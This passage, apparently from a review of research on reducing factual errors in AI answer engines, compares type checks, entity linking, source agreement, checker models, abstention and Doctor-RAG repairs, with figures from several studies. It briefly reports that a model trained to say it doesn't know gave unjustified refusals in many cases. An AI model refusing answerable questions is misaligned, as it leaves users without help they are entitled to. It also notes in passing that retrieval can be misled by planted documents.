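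The third error is a relation conflation. To see how often each outcome occurs, the researchers applied several versions of the check to 3,383 of the models' answers. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how many of the flagged answers would be wrong if 10% of all answers were wrong, which is close to the error rate Oumi found for AI Overviews.

| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong, at a 10% error rate |
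|---|---|---|---|
| The query returns nothing | 2.5% | 0.1% | 74% |
| Types of single items | 3.1% | 0.6% | 36% |
| The same, plus the types each relation allows | 8.0% | 8.8% | 9% |
| All rules in UniProt's official ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 11% |
| Rules derived from the data | 8.2% | 3.5% | 21% |

If $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the check flags and $f$ the share of correct answers it flags, the last column is

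$$\frac{ce}{ce+f(1-e)}$$

The ordinary type constraint did no better than flagging answers at random, which would give 10%. It failed mainly because the official ontology did not fit the data. For example, the ontology required one kind of value to be a decimal number, but all 139 such values in the database were whole numbers. Checks using rules derived from the data raised fewer false alarms but still missed more than nine in ten wrong answers.

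The model retried each flagged answer. With the full official ontology, retrying corrected 28.3% of the flagged wrong answers and made 1.0% of the flagged correct ones wrong. For 1,000 answers with 100 errors, this would mean about 170 retries, five corrections and one or two new errors. In the study, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 percentage points, depending on the model. A typical retry took 46 seconds and used about 66,000 tokens.

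The checks looked much better on errors the researchers had planted. When they swapped a term in a correct query for one of a different type, the official ontology caught 55% of the errors and the data-derived rules caught 78%. About 80% of these queries returned nothing, though, so the error was obvious without an ontology. When the researchers swapped in a value of the same type, the two checks caught only 3% and 6%. Neither check caught any of the 245 changes of meaning, such as asking for the largest value instead of the smallest.

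### How many wrong answers have the wrong type?

A type check for prose could at best catch answers that are the wrong kind of thing. Leung and colleagues print one wrong answer for each of their sixteen error types, which gives a rough idea of how common such answers are. Three of the sixteen seem to be of the wrong kind:

- Asked how a media company had raised money, the system named a company it had bought for $200 million.
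- Asked for Q. Ruiz's prison sentence, it gave a right to appeal.
- Asked for the facts of M. Harris's crime, it gave the verdict and the life sentence. Harris had tampered with the brakes of a business partner's car.

Another ten answers are wrong but of the right type, so a type check would miss them. In one, a patient's history includes Parkinson's disease, although the patient had been healthy before the current illness. In another, a company has reduced its debts by $50 million instead of $30 million. The last three mainly leave something out, which a type check would also miss.

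Three out of sixteen is 19%. The sorting behind this figure is one reader's judgement, as Leung and colleagues didn't sort the answers this way. They also chose the examples to illustrate their classes, not as a sample. Even if the sixteen were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true share from about 7% to 43%.

A real check would probably catch fewer than three. The usual types, such as person, place, date and amount, are too broad for these answers. An answer about the right to appeal "within 30 days" could even pass as a prison sentence, because it contains a length of time. A program would need separate types for raising money and spending it, and for a crime and its punishment, and it would have to work out from the question which one the user wants.

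In the news study by Suzgun and colleagues, 4.5% of the errors were entity misbindings, which is roughly the most that better entity linking could have corrected. A type check would have caught hardly any of the study's errors, because a fact attached to the wrong person usually still has the right type, and the multiple-choice options were normally all of one kind, such as five dates or five percentages.

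The UniProt figure of 8% is better evidence than the sixteen examples because it comes from real answers, but it concerns database queries. A type check would perform well if it caught one in ten errors in prose answers.

### Linking names before answering

Entity linking addresses entity conflation, an error that type rules mostly miss. It works best when the source identifies its subject. Each Wikipedia article has its own address, so Apple's system can identify a fact's subject from the address. For other web pages, the system uses a separate linking model, whose accuracy Khorshidi and colleagues don't report.

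In Chepurova and colleagues' system, merging different forms of a name had a large effect. F1 was 48.8% without the type rules and fell to 36.9% when the merging step was also removed. This shows the benefit of joining names that belong together, but the researchers did not count how often the step joined two different people. Requiring compatible types would not prevent it from merging Anna Keller with Marta Keller, since both are people.

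A system can also link the answer instead of the source. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) limited two Llama 3.1 models to a list of about 3.6 million entities with Wikipedia pages. The models gave more correct answers than when they wrote freely, and more still when a search first narrowed the list to candidates that suited the question. Part of the gain may come from spelling, since a free answer can be right but in a form the scorer doesn't recognise. The method can never return a person without a Wikipedia page, and the list alone doesn't show which of two people on it is the right one.

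### Agreement between sources

Agreement between sources or extractions can help against errors that occur in only one of them. Apple's system ranks competing values for the same fact by how many sources give each value, which extractor found it, how confident that extractor was and how much supporting detail came with it. Khorshidi and colleagues report that ranking raised precision from 91% to 98.8%. They don't separate the effect of agreement from that of the other factors or report how many true facts the system discarded.

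This remedy is less suited to the open web. Apple's system draws mainly on Wikipedia, where editors have already removed many false claims, and it has hours to update a fact. An answer engine has only seconds to respond, and the pages it retrieves may be copied from one another. For the supposed 49ers player, several pages agreed because the same man had written all of them. The experiments with planted documents showed the same weakness.

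### A second model as checker

Language models now do the checking that separate programs did in slot filling. Apple's system turns each extracted triple into a sentence, asks a second, smaller model whether the source text supports it, and keeps only the triples that get a "yes". The check reduced unsupported extractions by 35%, so it either passed about two thirds of them or removed them only at a later stage.

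*CheckRLM* (2026) applies the idea while a model is still working on an answer. It compares the model's reasoning with retrieved text and corrects contradictions. On five sets of questions, the model QwQ-32B averaged 45.4 with this check, compared with 41.5 for Search-o1, the best of the methods without it. These were laboratory tests with short answers. The check also adds model calls to every question.

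Orzechowski and colleagues also compared their type rules with a model that read the question, the query, the results and the answer. The model caught more wrong answers than the official ontology did, at a similar rate of false alarms. Among the planted errors, it caught all 41 changes of meaning that it judged, whereas the type rules had caught none.

The checker was less useful for correcting errors than for finding them. When the models received its reason for flagging an answer and tried again, they made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Because a system that can find an error may not be able to correct it, an answer engine may do better to delete a doubtful claim than to rewrite it.

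In the health audit of AI Overviews, the checking model HallOumi was stricter than the human coders, so using it to delete claims would have removed many statements that the cited pages support. A check against cited pages would have caught the false connection between the two Munich publishers, which no linked page mentioned, but not the football impostor, whose posts supported the claim.

### Checking every condition in the question

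Liang and colleagues found that search agents often accept an answer that violates a condition in the question. The obvious remedy is to test each candidate answer separately against every condition, of which the answer's type is only one.

*Constrained Entity Selection under Partial Knowledge for LLM-Based Knowledge Graph QA* (2026) tested constraints on candidate answers to two questions about a medical database. On the first question, the type constraint had the main effect, raising precision by four percentage points. The second question excluded some candidates, like a request for drugs that treat a disease but don't cause a certain side effect. Removing candidates that broke this condition raised precision from 17% to 62%. No correct answers were lost on either question.

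Two questions are too few for a general estimate, but the difference is plausible. Most wrong candidates for a drug question are also drugs, so checking their type rules out few of them. The method also depends on complete data. When the researchers randomly deleted 10% of the relevant links, precision fell because the program could no longer detect that some candidates broke a condition. An answer engine would have to find evidence for each condition on the web, perhaps with a separate search for every candidate.

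### Declining to answer

Classic extractors left a slot empty when they found nothing. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) describes a system that restores this behaviour with a database. A program extracts a triple from the model's answer and checks it against stored facts and rules. If the triple fails, the system declines to answer.

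The system answered 89.1% of the questions correctly and, by the study's measure, gave no false answers. Ordinary retrieval answered 89.5% correctly and the model alone 50.1%, so the check lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Training a model to say that it doesn't know worked much worse, since only 56.7% of its refusals were justified.

The test assumed that the program extracts every claim perfectly, which skips the hardest step for an answer engine. The splitter that Xu and colleagues used on AI Overviews missed about one fact in six, and missed claims would go unchecked. The facts also have to be in the database, and a system limited to stating those facts would leave out most news.

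Some of the rules could also reject true claims. For example, one rule in the paper is that a philosopher can influence another only if their lifetimes overlap. Applied strictly, this would rule out Aristotle's influence on Thomas Aquinas, who lived some 1,500 years later.

### Choosing a repair by type of error

Since the errors have different causes, a system could diagnose each one and then apply a suitable remedy. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on difficult questions that search agents had already answered wrongly. A small language model reads the record of the run, picks one of four error types and identifies the first faulty step. The system keeps everything before that step and repairs the rest.

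| Error type | Cases | Repair | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is right but in the wrong form | 376 | Rewrite the answer | 39.5% |
| The agent had the evidence but reasoned wrongly | 420 | Reason again from the last sound step | 24.1% |
| A good query found nothing useful | 1,633 | Reword the query and fetch more pages | 17.1% |
| The query itself was misguided | 702 | Make a new search plan | 13.1% |

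In one case, an agent had to decide whether Pulandian District or Kaiyuan, both in China, is further south. It had found pages showing that Pulandian is in the south of Liaoning province and Kaiyuan is in the northeast, but it answered Kaiyuan. A type constraint would have accepted the wrong answer, since both are places. The system then kept the pages and repeated only the reasoning, which gave the right answer, Pulandian.

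Across three kinds of agent and two language models, Doctor-RAG repaired between 12.4% and 22.5% of the failures, compared with between 6.9% and 16.6% for running the agent again. Doctor-RAG was also faster because it reused part of the earlier work. It took roughly four to seven minutes for all the failures in a set of questions, compared with eight to fifteen for complete reruns.

Two features of the test inflate the result. The diagnosing model receives the correct answer, which a public answer engine would not have. When an answer is in the wrong form, the system produces at least ten variants, and the repair counts as a success if any of them matches. Without the wrong-form cases, the system repaired about 17% of the failures.

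Correcting the diagnosis improved the repair rate only slightly. The model agreed with a larger model's diagnosis in 81.3% of cases. When Jiao and colleagues used the larger model's diagnosis in 587 cases where the two disagreed, the repair rate rose from 17.2% to 19.8%. Most of these disagreements were between the last two types in the table, and the repairs for both involve new searches.

### Costs and test settings

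None of these experiments changed a public answer engine. Apple's system comes closest because it is in regular use and was tested on real user queries, for which annotators preferred its answers to existing ones about two thirds of the time. But it supplies facts to a database and does not write answers from web pages on request.

| Remedy | Main error addressed | Cost | Setting of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
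| Type rules in the prompt | Type violations, invented relations | Longer prompts; someone must maintain the rules | Apple's database, laboratory |
| Restricted output | Invented names and relations | Unlisted people may become listed ones | Laboratory |
| Type check of the answer | Type violations | False alarms and retries | Laboratory |
| Entity linking | Entity conflation | Poor coverage of little-known people | Apple's database (effect not measured), laboratory |
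| Agreement between sources | Isolated errors | Rare but true facts may be lost | Apple's database, laboratory |
| Second model as checker | Unsupported claims, source misattribution | Another model call; some true claims lost | Apple's database, laboratory |
| Checking every condition | Neglected conditions | More searches per candidate | Two questions in a laboratory |
| Declining to answer | Unsupported claims | No answer where the database has gaps | Laboratory |
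| Repair by error type | Errors in search and reasoning | A diagnosis for each failure, which the system must first detect | Laboratory |

### Better retrieval and stronger models

Better search and better models might remove most answer-engine errors without constraints. Retrieval failures and source divergence made up most of the errors in the news study, and the two search-related types make up 75% of the errors in Doctor-RAG's table. Retrieval also brings much larger gains than checking. QwQ-32B answered 4.6% of the SimpleQA questions exactly right from memory and 24.2% with ordinary retrieval. Repeated searching with Search-o1 raised the share to 27.4%, and the check in *CheckRLM* added only another three points.

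Stronger models also seem to make fewer errors that a type rule can catch. Without an ontology, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered about 96% of the UniProt questions correctly, and the rules derived from the data caught none of their mistakes. The same rules caught 24% of the errors by Gemma 4 31B, a weaker model that answered 15.7% correctly. Putting the rules in the prompt raised Gemma's accuracy to 52.7%, while Sonnet's hardly changed. Rules take work to maintain, and they may be least useful for the models companies prefer.

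However, better retrieval does little to reduce the errors a language model makes in writing its answer. When Leung and colleagues improved their system's splitting and search, errors from chunking, retrieval and reranking fell from 560 to 246, but errors from the language model rose slightly, from 272 to 288, and went from a third of all errors to more than half. Some of the later language-model errors probably occurred in questions that had previously failed at an earlier stage, and the program that sorted the errors often assigned them to the wrong stage.

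Stronger models do not solve every problem either. In Oumi's tests, AI Overviews became more accurate after the change to Gemini 3, but a larger share of the correct answers were not fully supported by the pages they linked to. Sonnet's high score on UniProt came from program-generated questions. On questions written by people, most of the answers from Sonnet and one other model were wrong. Better search might bring up more pages about both Kellers, but the model would still have to avoid confusing the two women.

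These replies give good reason to keep checking claims, but less reason to use type constraints. Two annotators read a sample of 64 wrong UniProt answers that every type check had missed. The most common errors were following the wrong relation through the database and applying the wrong condition. Orzechowski and colleagues concluded that checking types and structure could have caught almost none of these errors, even with a flawless ontology.
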